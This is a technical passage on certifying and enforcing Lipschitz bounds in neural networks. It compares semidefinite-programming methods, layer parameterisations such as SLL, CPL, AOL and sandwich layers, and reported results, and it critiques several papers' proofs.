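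Both versions give valid bounds, because any positive multipliers that satisfy the LMI prove one. Neither can beat a full solution of LipSDP with the same kind of multipliers. ECLipsE-Fast is also never worse than the norm product, since its choice of multiplier makes every eigenvalue of S_j at least 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C_j S_(j-1)⁻¹ C_jᵀ. (The paper's proof prints an equality here, which would make the method always return the norm product. Its own results show that it does better.)

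Xu and Sivaranjani's results for two of their random networks were:

| Method | Bound, 20 layers of 100 | Time | Bound, 50 layers of 40 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 0.346 | – | 260.8 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 | 0.07 s | 191.7 | 0.04 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.310 | 210 s | 190.5 | 216 s |
| ECLipsE | 0.276 | 36 s | 137.4 | 28 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 | 789 s | 137.0 | 499 s |

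Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time therefore reduced accuracy very little. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks, taking more than 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.6 seconds on a laptop. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks to future work.

### LipDiff and first-order solvers

Standard SDP solvers work with the whole matrix at every step. First-order methods use only gradients, which suits the software and hardware researchers already use for training. LipDiff (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the constraint M ⪯ 0 with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of M and minimises the penalised bound by gradient descent.

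Such a method can yield a valid bound even if it stops before M ⪯ 0 holds. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of M is still a small positive number ε. For changes that the network can produce, ‖Δy‖² is at most L²‖Δx‖² + ε‖z‖², where z again stacks the input change and all the hidden changes. The layers' spectral norms give a constant K with ‖z‖² ≤ K‖Δx‖², so √(L² + εK) is a valid bound. In a deep network K can be so large that even a tiny ε makes the bound too loose to be useful.

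This may explain LipDiff's poor results in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests. With 80 neurons per layer, its bound was 1.7 times the norm product at 20 layers and 156 times at 30 layers. With 50 layers of 40 neurons, it was 2.6 million times as large as the norm product. LipDiff took 532 seconds on two data-centre GPUs for 75 layers of 80 neurons.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, report better results for LipDiff on image classifiers. It gave a bound of 14.8 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On an 18-layer residual network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it gave 52,546 after more than eight hours and used 117 gigabytes of memory. The standard version estimates eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, which approaches the largest one from below, so a certificate needs a more careful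 check at the end. A version with exact eigenvalues could not handle the ImageNet network.

### What RS-LMI guarantees

ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a cheaper method for training, the randomised subspace LMI or RS-LMI. It starts from a theorem that splits LipSDP into one condition per layer, τ_k I − W_kᵀW_k ⪰ 0. The smallest τ_k that satisfies this is the squared spectral norm of W_k, so multiplying the values of √τ_k gives the product of spectral norms. The theorem states that this product equals the LipSDP bound, which is wrong. In the two-neuron example above, LipSDP gives 2 and the product is 4. The product is still a valid upper bound for a feed-forward network, but the split discards what LipSDP gains over it.

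RS-LMI then draws a random matrix G_k with m columns, far fewer than the layer has inputs, and requires only

G_kᵀ(τ_k I − W_kᵀW_k)G_k ⪰ 0.

The full condition implies the projected condition, but the reverse is false, because the projected condition applies only to combinations of the columns of G_k. For example, let W be diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and let G be the single column (0, 1). The projected condition holds with τ = 1, although the spectral norm of W is 3.

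Random directions do not remove the problem. If W has rank one and n inputs, a random m-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction m/n of the squared length of W's one sensitive direction. The projected condition then typically holds for a τ of about m/n times the correct value. With n = 1,000 and m = 50, √τ would be too small by a factor of about 4.5 in a single layer.

During training, RS-LMI penalises the positive eigenvalues of G_kᵀW_kᵀW_kG_k − τ_k I instead of imposing a hard constraint. The penalty has the identity in place of G_kᵀG_k, which changes the condition unless the columns of G_k are orthonormal. If the entries of G_k have variance 1/m, random-projection theory makes a large underestimate unlikely, but only for weights chosen independently of G_k. RS-LMI draws G_k once and then trains the weights with that same matrix, so the weights can grow in directions that the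 penalty never measures.

ul Abdeen and colleagues claim that at convergence ‖W_k‖ ≤ √τ_k holds "with high probability", and they cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections. They give no proof for trained weights, no required number of columns and no probability of failure. What they prove is therefore limited to the full, unprojected condition, which gives the norm product. Computing the spectral norms of the finished layers would give a valid bound for a feed-forward network, but it might be larger than the reported one.

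The reported figures need to be read with this in mind:

| Data and method | Accuracy | Reported L | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GloRo | 99% | 25.97 | 450 s | 194 MB |
| MNIST, LipDiff | 98% | 14.76 | 179 s | 2,640 MB |
| MNIST, RS-LMI | 98.8% | 15.09 | 39 s | 214 MB |
| ImageNet, GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 s | 5.3 GB |
| ImageNet, LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 s | 117 GB |
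| ImageNet, RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 s | 5.4 GB |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and GloRo is a training method that uses the norm product. The accuracies differ, so each row seems to describe a different trained network, and the table cannot show which method gives the tightest bound for a given network. RS-LMI has a lower L than GloRo, but the difference could come from different weights or from underestimated norms. RS-LMI uses much less time and memory than LipDiff, but it solves a much easier problem.

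The bound for the ImageNet network is also doubtful because the network has skip paths, and the theorem covers only feed-forward networks. For the block x + ReLU(x), the product of norms is 1, but the true Lipschitz constant is 2. Even if the bound of 65,464 were valid, certifying an image at radius 36/255 would require a margin of about 13,000.

### Training under the inequality

When the weights are also unknown, the matrix inequality is no longer linear, because the blocks Λ_jC_j are products of two unknowns. Pauli, Koch and colleagues fixed the multipliers in their 2020 paper, which makes the condition an LMI in the weights. Poor multipliers restrict the weights more than necessary, and finding good ones usually requires solving LipSDP on a network trained beforehand. Training then alternates between gradient steps on the loss and an SDP that moves the weights towards the set satisfying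 the LMI. Projecting the weights onto that set after each gradient step would also require solving an SDP every time.

A barrier method instead adds a term such as −log det(−M) to the loss. The term grows without limit as an eigenvalue of M approaches zero from below, which keeps gradient descent inside the acceptable set as long as no step is large enough to cross the boundary. An ordinary penalty only discourages violations, so the finished network needs a separate check.

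ul Abdeen and colleagues' other method, Lip-Loop, changes variables so that the condition becomes linear in the transformed weights and multipliers together. A non-linear equation still connects these to the weights that the network uses, and the algorithm stops when the mismatch falls below a tolerance. The LMI therefore holds for slightly different weights, and the final network again needs checking. The method also derives its slope limits from an assumed range of inputs, so a bound that uses those limits holds only within that range.

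On a small MNIST network, ul Abdeen and colleagues report L = 140.6 and 96.5% accuracy after ordinary training. Fixed multipliers gave L = 13.2 and 96.3% accuracy, the barrier method 16.9 and 97.2%, and Lip-Loop 9.8 and 97.1%. At this scale, the constraint reduced L by a factor of at least 8 and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Solving the LMI repeatedly during training can take too long. LipSDP-Neuron took 789 seconds on Xu and Sivaranjani's network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, so solving a problem of that size at each of 10,000 training steps would take about 91 days. Solving it less often helps, but each solution still requires much more computation as the network grows. A direct parameterisation removes the solver from training by using a formula that turns any set of unconstrained numbers into weights that satisfy the LMI. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust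 those numbers.

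## Residual blocks with one hidden layer that satisfy the inequality by construction

For a residual block with an identity skip path and one hidden layer, the LMI at L = 1 requires B = −C_1ᵀΛ_1 and then reduces to BᵀB ⪯ 2Λ_1, where X ⪯ Y means that Y − X has no negative eigenvalues. Araujo and colleagues turn this solution into a trainable block, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL).

They write W for the transpose of C_1 and choose the multiplier Λ_1 = 2T⁻¹, where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries T_i. The requirement on B then gives B = −2WT⁻¹, so the block is

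h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

Putting this B into BᵀB ⪯ 2Λ_1 gives 4T⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹ ⪯ 4T⁻¹. Multiplying by T on both sides and dividing by 4 leaves

WᵀW ⪯ T.

Any W and T that satisfy this inequality make the block 1-Lipschitz, whatever the biases, provided the activation slopes lie in [0, 1].

Column i of W, written w_i, is the weight vector of neuron i. The neuron takes the dot product of its input with w_i, then subtracts a multiple of w_i from the input. A larger T_i makes this multiple smaller. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products w_iᵀw_j, so T has to account for the lengths of the weight vectors and the overlap between them.

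### A block that computes −|x|

The smallest example has W = T = 1 and no bias. With ReLU the block is x − 2ReLU(x), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns a positive x into −x, so it computes −|x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The triangle inequality gives an upper bound of 3 for one block and 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, for a composition of 20 such blocks.

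The condition on T is exact here. For positive x the slope is 1 − 2/T. At T = 2 the slope is zero, which gives the earlier example x − ReLU(x). At T = 0.5, which violates the condition, the slope is −3.

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* that, in more dimensions, a single neuron with no bias and T equal to the squared length of w is the Householder activation. If a block has several neurons with perpendicular weight vectors and each T_i equals the squared length of w_i, each active neuron contributes a reflection, so the block preserves the length of gradients too.

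### CPL and SLL: two ways to choose T

To make W free, T has to come from a formula that satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T for every W. One simple choice sets every T_i to the squared spectral norm ‖W‖², which is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. This gives the convex potential layer (CPL),

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

Meunier and colleagues derived this layer before SLL, without using an LMI. They started from a convex function of x, called the potential. For ReLU, the potential is half the sum of the squared neuron outputs, and its gradient is Wσ(Wᵀx + b). If two points move continuously down the gradient of a convex function, the distance between them never grows. A layer moves them in a finite step, which can push them apart if it is too long. The gradient of this potential has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖², so the distance cannot grow for any step size up to 2/‖W‖², which is the step size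 CPL uses.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses the same block inside transformers, with a trainable step size τ. This step size corresponds to T_i = 2/τ for every neuron, so the limit on τ is equivalent to the condition WᵀW ⪯ T.

SLL gives each neuron its own value,

T_i = Σ_j |w_iᵀw_j| q_j/q_i,

where the q_i are positive trainable numbers, one per neuron. Araujo and colleagues prove that this T is large enough with the Gershgorin circle theorem. There is also an elementary proof, which extends one that Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave for equal q_i. For any vector z,

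zᵀWᵀWz ≤ Σ_i Σ_j |w_iᵀw_j| |z_i| |z_j|.

The product |z_i||z_j| is at most half of (q_j/q_i)z_i² + (q_i/q_j)z_j². Substituting this bound and collecting terms turns the right-hand side into Σ_i T_i z_i², which is zᵀTz.

The two formulas can give very different blocks. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, so WᵀW is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. CPL uses T_i = 1 for both neurons. With ReLU and no bias, the first coordinate becomes −|x_1|, but the second becomes x_2 − 0.02 ReLU(x_2), which is almost the identity. SLL uses T_1 = 1 and T_2 = 0.01, so each coordinate x_i becomes −|x_i|. A long weight vector weakens every neuron in a CPL block, but in SLL it weakens only its own neuron and those whose weight vectors are not orthogonal to it.

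CPL can also give a stronger branch than SLL. Suppose three weight vectors of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so CPL uses T_i = 1.5. With equal q_i, SLL uses 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 for every neuron, which makes its branch a quarter weaker. Unequal q_i can't bring all three values below 2, because the neuron with the smallest q_i always has T_i of at least 2. SLL's values are larger because its formula takes absolute values, which ignores that overlaps with different signs can partly cancel. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes SLL as a generalisation of CPL. This is true of the condition WᵀW ⪯ T, but the row-sum formula can't always give the T that CPL would choose.

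### What the trainable scales add

With ReLU, the scales q_i do not make the layer more expressive, although Araujo and colleagues expected them to. ReLU(cz) equals c ReLU(z) for any positive c, so a network can absorb the scales into its weights. Multiplying the weight vector and bias of each neuron i by q_i, and then setting all the scales to 1, multiplies T_i by q_i². The neuron's output and its write-back direction are each multiplied by q_i, so the changes cancel and the block computes the same function. This argument does not apply to tanh or sigmoid. Even with ReLU, the scales can still affect how gradient descent moves through the weights, but the published comparisons with other layers do not isolate this effect.

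A similar rescaling relates SLL to CPL. For an SLL block with ReLU, dividing the i-th weight vector and bias by √T_i and then applying the CPL formula gives the same branch multiplied by a constant of at least 1. In the two-neuron example, CPL computes −|x| in both coordinates once the second weight vector has length 1. So if SLL outperforms CPL in practice, the reason is more likely to be training or computation than a stronger branch.

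The scales also caused an error in the original SLL code. To avoid division by zero, the code divided by q_i + 10⁻⁶ instead of q_i, which made T_i too small. The effect is negligible when q_i is near 1, but in the one-neuron example with W = 1, q = 10⁻⁶ would give T = 0.5 and a slope of −3. Kai Hu and colleagues found the error, and Araujo and colleagues published a correction in October 2023. One of their remedies keeps the 10⁻⁶ during training and removes it before certification. Another writes each q_i as the exponential of an unconstrained number. The certified accuracies of the three larger CIFAR-10 networks fell after the correction. Fixing all the scales at 1 would also have removed the problem, without excluding any function that a ReLU block can compute.

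A neuron whose weights are all zero still has T_i = 0, which has no inverse. It adds nothing to the block's output, so an implementation can leave it out.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert uses the same condition without a skip path. It is the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b, where T_i is the sum of |w_iᵀw_j| over all j. The squared length of WT^(−1/2)z is zᵀT^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2)z. This is at most ‖z‖² if WᵀW ⪯ T, so the scaled matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.

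Every T that satisfies the condition gives both a linear layer and a residual block:

| Entries of T | Linear layer | Residual block |
|---|---|---|
| Squared spectral norm of W | Spectral normalisation | CPL |
| 1, for W with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b) |
| Row sums of the absolute values in WᵀW | AOL | SLL with all q_i equal |
| The same row sums, scaled by q_j/q_i | AOL with scales | SLL |

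The linear layers can be followed by any 1-Lipschitz activation, including GroupSort and MaxMin, which the proof for the residual blocks does not cover. However, the bound for the network is again a product of spectral norms, which does not account for how layers and activations interact. Adding the scales q_i to AOL gives no new layers, because AOL without them produces the same scaled matrix when column i of W is first multiplied by q_i. This holds for every activation, since the scaling comes before the activation, although Araujo and colleagues suggest that the scales might improve on AOL.

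Prach and Lampert found that the weights of trained AOL layers came close to orthogonal, although the formula doesn't require it. They attribute this to the signal a layer loses when its columns overlap. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, AOL divides W by √2, which leaves a spectral norm of √0.75, or about 0.87. Ten layers with this norm would shrink any difference between two inputs to at most 24% of its size. A classifier needs large differences between its scores to fit the training data, so gradient descent tends to reduce the overlap. If the columns are exactly perpendicular, T equals WᵀW and the scaled matrix preserves lengths.

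Araujo and colleagues prove that, among all diagonal T for which T − WᵀW is diagonally dominant, the AOL choice brings the scaled matrix closest to an orthogonal one. A matrix is diagonally dominant here if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The theorem compares values of T for a fixed W, so it does not explain why training moves W itself towards orthogonality. The lost-signal argument does address that, but it is informal.

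### The limits of tied weights

SLL ties the output weights B to the input weights C_1, up to the scale of each neuron. This halves the number of weights in the block and restricts the functions the block can compute.

For a single neuron, the restriction is unavoidable. If the identity path preserves the length of every input change, the neuron can avoid stretching any of them only by writing in the direction it reads from, with the opposite sign. Suppose instead that a neuron reads x_2 and writes to x_1, so that the block adds 0.1 ReLU(x_2) to x_1 and leaves everything else unchanged. This block has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.05. Weakening the neuron brings the constant closer to 1, but it stays above 1 until the neuron has no effect.

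With several neurons, the LMI also excludes some blocks that are 1-Lipschitz. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, pairs of ReLUs can compute any linear map, including one that gives a 90-degree rotation when added to the identity path. The resulting block preserves all distances, but no diagonal Λ_1 gives B = −C_1ᵀΛ_1, so the block does not satisfy the LMI.

No single SLL block can produce that 90-degree rotation. The block multiplies a small input change by I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D has 1 for each active ReLU and 0 for each inactive one. This matrix is symmetric, but a 90-degree rotation matrix is not. Two blocks can produce the rotation, because two successive reflections make a rotation, but the biases must keep the relevant ReLUs active for all inputs of interest.

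Five such blocks with linear activations can represent any 1-Lipschitz linear map from a space to itself, contrary to Meunier and colleagues' claim in an appendix that some 1-Lipschitz linear maps are out of reach for any number of blocks. The map's matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and a second orthogonal matrix. One block can produce the diagonal matrix. Each orthogonal matrix takes two blocks, because it is the product of two symmetric orthogonal matrices and one block can produce each of those. For non-linear functions, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* cites a proof that residual networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

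For a bound L other than 1, Wang and Manchester describe multiplying the input and output of an SLL block by factors whose product is L. They note that this does not produce every residual block that satisfies the LMI at that L. For example, the LMI certifies the block that adds 0.1 ReLU(x_2) to x_1 at L = 1.052, but no rescaled SLL block can produce it, because a rescaled SLL block also has a symmetric Jacobian and this block's Jacobian is not symmetric when x_2 > 0.

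The branch also has only one hidden layer, which Juston and colleagues consider the main weakness of SLL because the blocks in standard residual networks usually contain two or more layers. Stacking SLL blocks adds depth, but each block applies only one activation before its branch output is added to the skip path. Putting more layers inside the branch requires a different solution of the LMI, because with an identity skip path and L = 1 the output matrix B would have to be zero.

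### Convolutional versions

For images, W becomes a convolution. PyTorch can apply Wᵀ with a convolution and W with a transposed convolution. The CPL formula stays the same, and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the convolution as a linear map on whole images.

AOL and SLL need the row sums of WᵀW, a matrix that would be huge if written out. Prach and Lampert avoid constructing it by convolving the filters with each other. A filter is the same at every position, so all positions in a channel can share one value of T_i. To find it, they convolve that channel's filters with those of every channel, including itself, and sum the absolute values of the results. For a one-dimensional signal and the filter (1, −1), the overlaps of the filter with its shifted copies are −1, 2 and −1, so T_i = 4 for any signal length.

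For 64 channels and 3-by-3 filters, this calculation produces 64 × 64 × 25 numbers, or about 100,000, instead of the 4.3 billion entries of the full matrix for a 32-by-32 image.

The block adds its branch to its input, so the output must have the same size as the input. Image classifiers, however, usually reduce the resolution and increase the number of channels as they go deeper. Meunier and colleagues add channels filled with zeros and remove dimensions by discarding some outputs, and neither operation can increase distances. The library *Orthogonium* (2026) has a more flexible solution, which places one orthogonal convolution before an SLL block and another after it. The second convolution can skip positions to reduce the resolution. The library then merges these convolutions with those of the block, so the skip path also becomes a convolution, as in the transition blocks of ordinary residual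 networks. The result is still 1-Lipschitz because it is a composition of 1-Lipschitz maps.

### Cost in training and at inference

Training changes W at every step, so T has to change with it. CPL estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ and rescales it until it settles on the direction that W stretches most. Meunier and colleagues run only one iteration per training step and keep the vector for the next step. This works because the weights change slowly, and it adds about as much arithmetic as one or two extra images in a batch of 256. (They describe computing the spectral norm as NP-hard, which is true of some other matrix norms but not of this one.)

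One power iteration is not enough for a certificate, because the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below and a low estimate makes the step too long. If the estimate is 1% too low, a CPL block can have a Lipschitz constant of about 1.04. Meunier and colleagues therefore run 100 iterations per layer after training, which they consider sufficient for convergence. AOL and SLL use a closed formula, so in exact arithmetic their bound does not depend on convergence.

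The closed formula takes little computation for convolutions. With 60 channels and 3-by-3 filters, it needs about 17 million multiplications, roughly half as many as applying one convolution to a 32-by-32 image. It takes more computation for dense layers. For d inputs and n hidden neurons, computing WᵀW takes about dn² multiplications, while passing a batch of N images through the block takes about 2Ndn. With 4,096 hidden neurons and a batch of 256, the formula takes eight times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

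The published training times are for networks with the same numbers of blocks and channels:

| Size | Convolutional blocks | Dense blocks | CPL, seconds per epoch | SLL, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 7 | 22 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Large | 90 | 15 | 93 | 55 |
| Extra large | 120 | 15 | 163 | 105 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. SLL appears faster, but the operation counts above do not explain why. Araujo and colleagues list the same time for the largest CPL network as the original CPL paper, so the two columns may come from different hardware. They trained SLL for 1,000 epochs, compared with 200 for CPL. At the listed speeds, training the largest network took about 29 hours for SLL and 9 for CPL.

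Both blocks remain practical in very deep networks. Meunier and colleagues trained CPL networks of up to 1,000 layers without batch normalisation or gradient clipping, which are commonly used to stabilise training, but the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

W is fixed after training, so T has to be computed only once per layer. An AOL layer can store the scaled matrix WT^(−1/2) in place of W, and then runs as fast as an ordinary linear layer. A ReLU residual block can store the same scaled matrix, with each bias divided by √T_i. It still needs two matrix multiplications or convolutions per input, one with the transpose to compute the hidden layer and one with the matrix itself to return to the skip path.

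## Sandwich layers: a complete parameterisation for feed-forward networks

SLL satisfies the LMI one residual block at a time. For feed-forward networks, Wang and Manchester found a formula that turns any parameter values into weights that satisfy the LMI of the whole network. The formula can also produce every set of weights that satisfies the LMI, so training with it rules out no weights that LipSDP-Neuron could certify at the chosen L.

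### Factorising the inequality

For ReLU and other activations with slopes in [0, 1], Wang and Manchester write the LMI as H ⪰ 0, with an extra row and column for the output. With two hidden layers, H has these blocks:

| | Δx | Δw_1 | Δw_2 | Δy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | L I | −C_1ᵀΛ_1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Δw_1** | −Λ_1C_1 | 2Λ_1 | −C_2ᵀΛ_2 | 0 |
| **Δw_2** | 0 | −Λ_2C_2 | 2Λ_2 | −Bᵀ |
| **Δy** | 0 | 0 | −B | L I |

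Compared with the matrix M, the signs are reversed and the multipliers are divided by L.

Any matrix of the form FFᵀ is positive semidefinite, because vᵀFFᵀv is the squared length of Fᵀv. We can therefore choose F freely and read the weights off the product, provided that FFᵀ has the pattern of H. The zeros are easy to obtain, by giving F blocks only on its diagonal and directly below it. The blocks 2Λ_j are harder, because they must be diagonal matrices. Wang and Manchester give the row of F for hidden layer j the blocks −√2 Ψ_jQ_j and √2 Ψ_jP_j, where Ψ_j is a positive diagonal matrix and

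P_jP_jᵀ + Q_jQ_jᵀ = I.

The diagonal block of the product is then 2Ψ_j², so Λ_j = Ψ_j². (The paper's main text gives half this value, but its proof uses Ψ_j², which agrees with the formulas for the first and last layers.) The first diagonal block of F is √L I, and the output row has the blocks −√L Q_(n+1) and √L P_(n+1). For n hidden layers the weights are

C_1 = √(2L) Ψ_1⁻¹Q_1,

C_j = 2Ψ_j⁻¹Q_jP_(j-1)ᵀΨ_(j-1) for j = 2, …, n,

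B = √(2L) Q_(n+1)P_nᵀΨ_n.

Each matrix C_j after the first contains factors from two neighbouring layers, so changing P_1 and Ψ_1, for example, changes both the first layer and C_2.

The remaining constraint is that the rows of P_j and Q_j, placed side by side, are perpendicular and have length 1. The Cayley transform produces such matrices from unconstrained ones. For any square matrix U and any matrix V of the right shape, let

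Z = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV, Pᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Qᵀ = −2V(I + Z)⁻¹.

Since Z + Zᵀ = 2VᵀV, expanding the products shows that (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4VᵀV = (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z), which gives PPᵀ + QQᵀ = I. The matrix I + Z is always invertible because vᵀ(I + Z)v ≥ ‖v‖² for every v. For example, the scalars U = 0 and V = 1/2 give Z = 1/4, P = 0.6 and Q = −0.8, so P² + Q² = 1. The entries of Ψ_j are exponentials of unconstrained parameters, so they are always positive.

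### The sandwich layer

Software usually builds networks from separate layers, so the coupling between neighbours is inconvenient. Wang and Manchester remove it by cutting each C_j between Q_j and P_(j-1)ᵀ and assigning the two halves to different layers. This gives the sandwich layer,

h_out = √2 PᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Qh_in + b).

The network multiplies its input by √L, applies n such layers, and finishes with the linear layer √L Q_(n+1)h_n plus a bias.

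Each sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz. To see this, let Δw be the change in the activation's output and write s = ΨΔw. The slope condition with multiplier Ψ² gives ‖s‖² ≤ √2 sᵀQΔh_in. Since PPᵀ = I − QQᵀ,

‖Δh_out‖² = 2‖s‖² − 2‖Qᵀs‖² ≤ ‖Δh_in‖² − ‖Δh_in − √2 Qᵀs‖² ≤ ‖Δh_in‖².

For example, a sandwich layer might have one input, two ReLU neurons, no bias, Ψ = I, U = 0 and V = (−1, 1)/√2. The Cayley transform then gives a P whose four entries are all 1/2, and Q is the column (1, −1)/√2. For an input h, the neurons receive h and −h, so both outputs equal |h|/√2. The inputs 3 and −1 are 4 apart, and their outputs, about (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, 0.71), are 2 apart. The inputs 3 and 1 are 2 apart, and so are their outputs. Adding a final layer with Q_2 = (1, 1)/√2 gives a network that computes |x| with L = 1.

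Wang and Manchester describe Ψ as a way for training to search over many activation shapes, which is true for tanh. Their experiments use ReLU by default, though, and with ReLU, Ψ, like the scales q_i in SLL, adds no new functions. It only rescales the biases, since ΨReLU(Ψ⁻¹v + b) equals ReLU(v + Ψb). The formula still needs Ψ to reach all the weights that the LMI allows, because Ψ affects the weights C_j.

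For convolutions, Wang and Manchester apply the Cayley transform after a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into one small matrix per frequency. A layer with 64 hidden channels on a 32-by-32 image needs 544 inverses of 64-by-64 complex matrices at each training step. After training, the weights are fixed, so the inverses don't need to be recomputed.

### What completeness means

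Wang and Manchester's main theorem is that a feed-forward network with activation slopes in [0, 1] satisfies the LMI at L, for some positive diagonal multipliers, if and only if some choice of the free numbers in the formulas above produces its weights. They call a parameterisation with this property complete.

The proof that the formulas cover every solution of the LMI starts from weights and multipliers that satisfy it. It sets Ψ_j to the square root of Λ_j and factorises H one block at a time from the top left corner. Each step fixes Q_j and determines P_j up to multiplication by an orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform cannot produce a P with eigenvalue −1, but multiplying by a suitable orthogonal matrix always avoids that case.

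The theorem does not cover every 1-Lipschitz network, because some fail the LMI at L = 1. One example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has Lipschitz constant 1. Its weights differ from those of the |x| network only in the sign of one output weight. As with MaxMin, the separate slope conditions allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, so the smallest bound the LMI gives is 2, and no choice of free numbers produces these weights at L = 1.

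This restricts the weights more than the functions the network can compute. For example, the network ReLU(x + 10) − 10 also computes x for all inputs of at least −10, and it satisfies the LMI at L = 1.

### Joint and separate bounds

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that the usual way to build a 1-Lipschitz network is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz. A feed-forward network satisfies the LMI at L = 1 if all its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, but the converse is false. For example, the |x| network satisfies the LMI at L = 1, but its weight matrices C_1 = (1, −1)ᵀ and B = (1, 1) each have norm √2, so the product of norms is 2.

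Rescaling the hidden neurons or adding more of them cannot bring the product of the two norms below 2. In any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes |x|, neurons with positive input weights must produce the slope 1 for large positive x, and neurons with negative input weights must produce the slope −1 for large negative x. The absolute values of the products of input and output weights therefore sum to at least 2, and this sum cannot exceed the product of the norms. The LMI gives a smaller bound because a change in x pushes the two neurons of the |x| network in opposite directions, so their effects on the output cannot add up.

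The LMI also allows uneven scaling between layers. If C_1 is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and B is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 100, the product of their norms is 10,000. The formula produces these weights at L = 1 with Ψ_1 = B, P_1 = Q_1 = I/√2 and Q_2 = I.

Each sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz on its own, yet a stack of them is as expressive as the joint LMI allows. This is because the boundary between two layers falls inside a weight matrix, at a point that training can adjust. *LipSSM* (2026) extends the approach to stacked state-space models, which process sequences by updating an internal state. It also uses a Cayley transform, and consecutive layers share a matrix used to measure the size of changes in the signal passed between them.

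Wang and Manchester compared the layers by fitting a square wave with networks of eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. The wave has jumps, so a network fits it best by using all the slope that its bound allows. The table gives the largest stretch that a search found, as a percentage of L:

| L | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
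| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

At L = 1, the product of the sandwich network's weight matrix norms was 65.9. The percentages also depend on how well each network trained, so they do not measure only how loose the bounds are. But the orthogonal and AOL layers were each at least 99% tight at L = 1, which suggests that most of the looseness in those networks' bounds came from multiplying the layers' bounds.

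### Why a skip path breaks the construction

A skip path Ax adds the block −A to the bottom left corner of H and −Aᵀ to the top right. If F has blocks only on and directly below its diagonal, FFᵀ has zeros in those corners. The output row of F therefore needs an extra block, −A/√L, in its first column.

With two or more hidden layers, this extra block creates a non-zero product in the Δw_1 column of H's last row, where H must be zero. Cancelling it requires another block in the next column of F, and the problem repeats until the output row is full. The new blocks depend on all earlier layers. If f_0, …, f_(n+1) are the blocks of that row, the sum of f_if_iᵀ must equal L I. The constraint on the output row is no longer local, and one Cayley transform can no longer satisfy it.

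When A = I and L = 1, the skip block accounts for the whole sum, so every other block in the row must be zero, which again gives B = 0.

Wang and Manchester's assumptions permit linear activations, so a feed-forward network could imitate a skip path by carrying x in extra neurons. But the LMI allows those neurons any slope from 0 to 1. For x − 2ReLU(x), the bound must therefore cover the case where the carried copy of x has slope 0 and −2ReLU(x) has slope −2, which makes it at least 2. SLL certifies the same block at L = 1. Juston and colleagues instead keep the skip path and factorise the resulting matrix with a block LDLᵀ decomposition.

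### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network replaces the sequence of layers with a single equation,

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), y = Gz + b_y,

where z contains all the hidden neurons and each neuron can depend on any other. If W is strictly lower triangular, each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the network is an ordinary feed-forward one, possibly with skip paths. Provided that the equation has a unique solution for every input, L is a valid bound if

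2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/L)(GᵀG + ΛUUᵀΛ) ⪰ 0.

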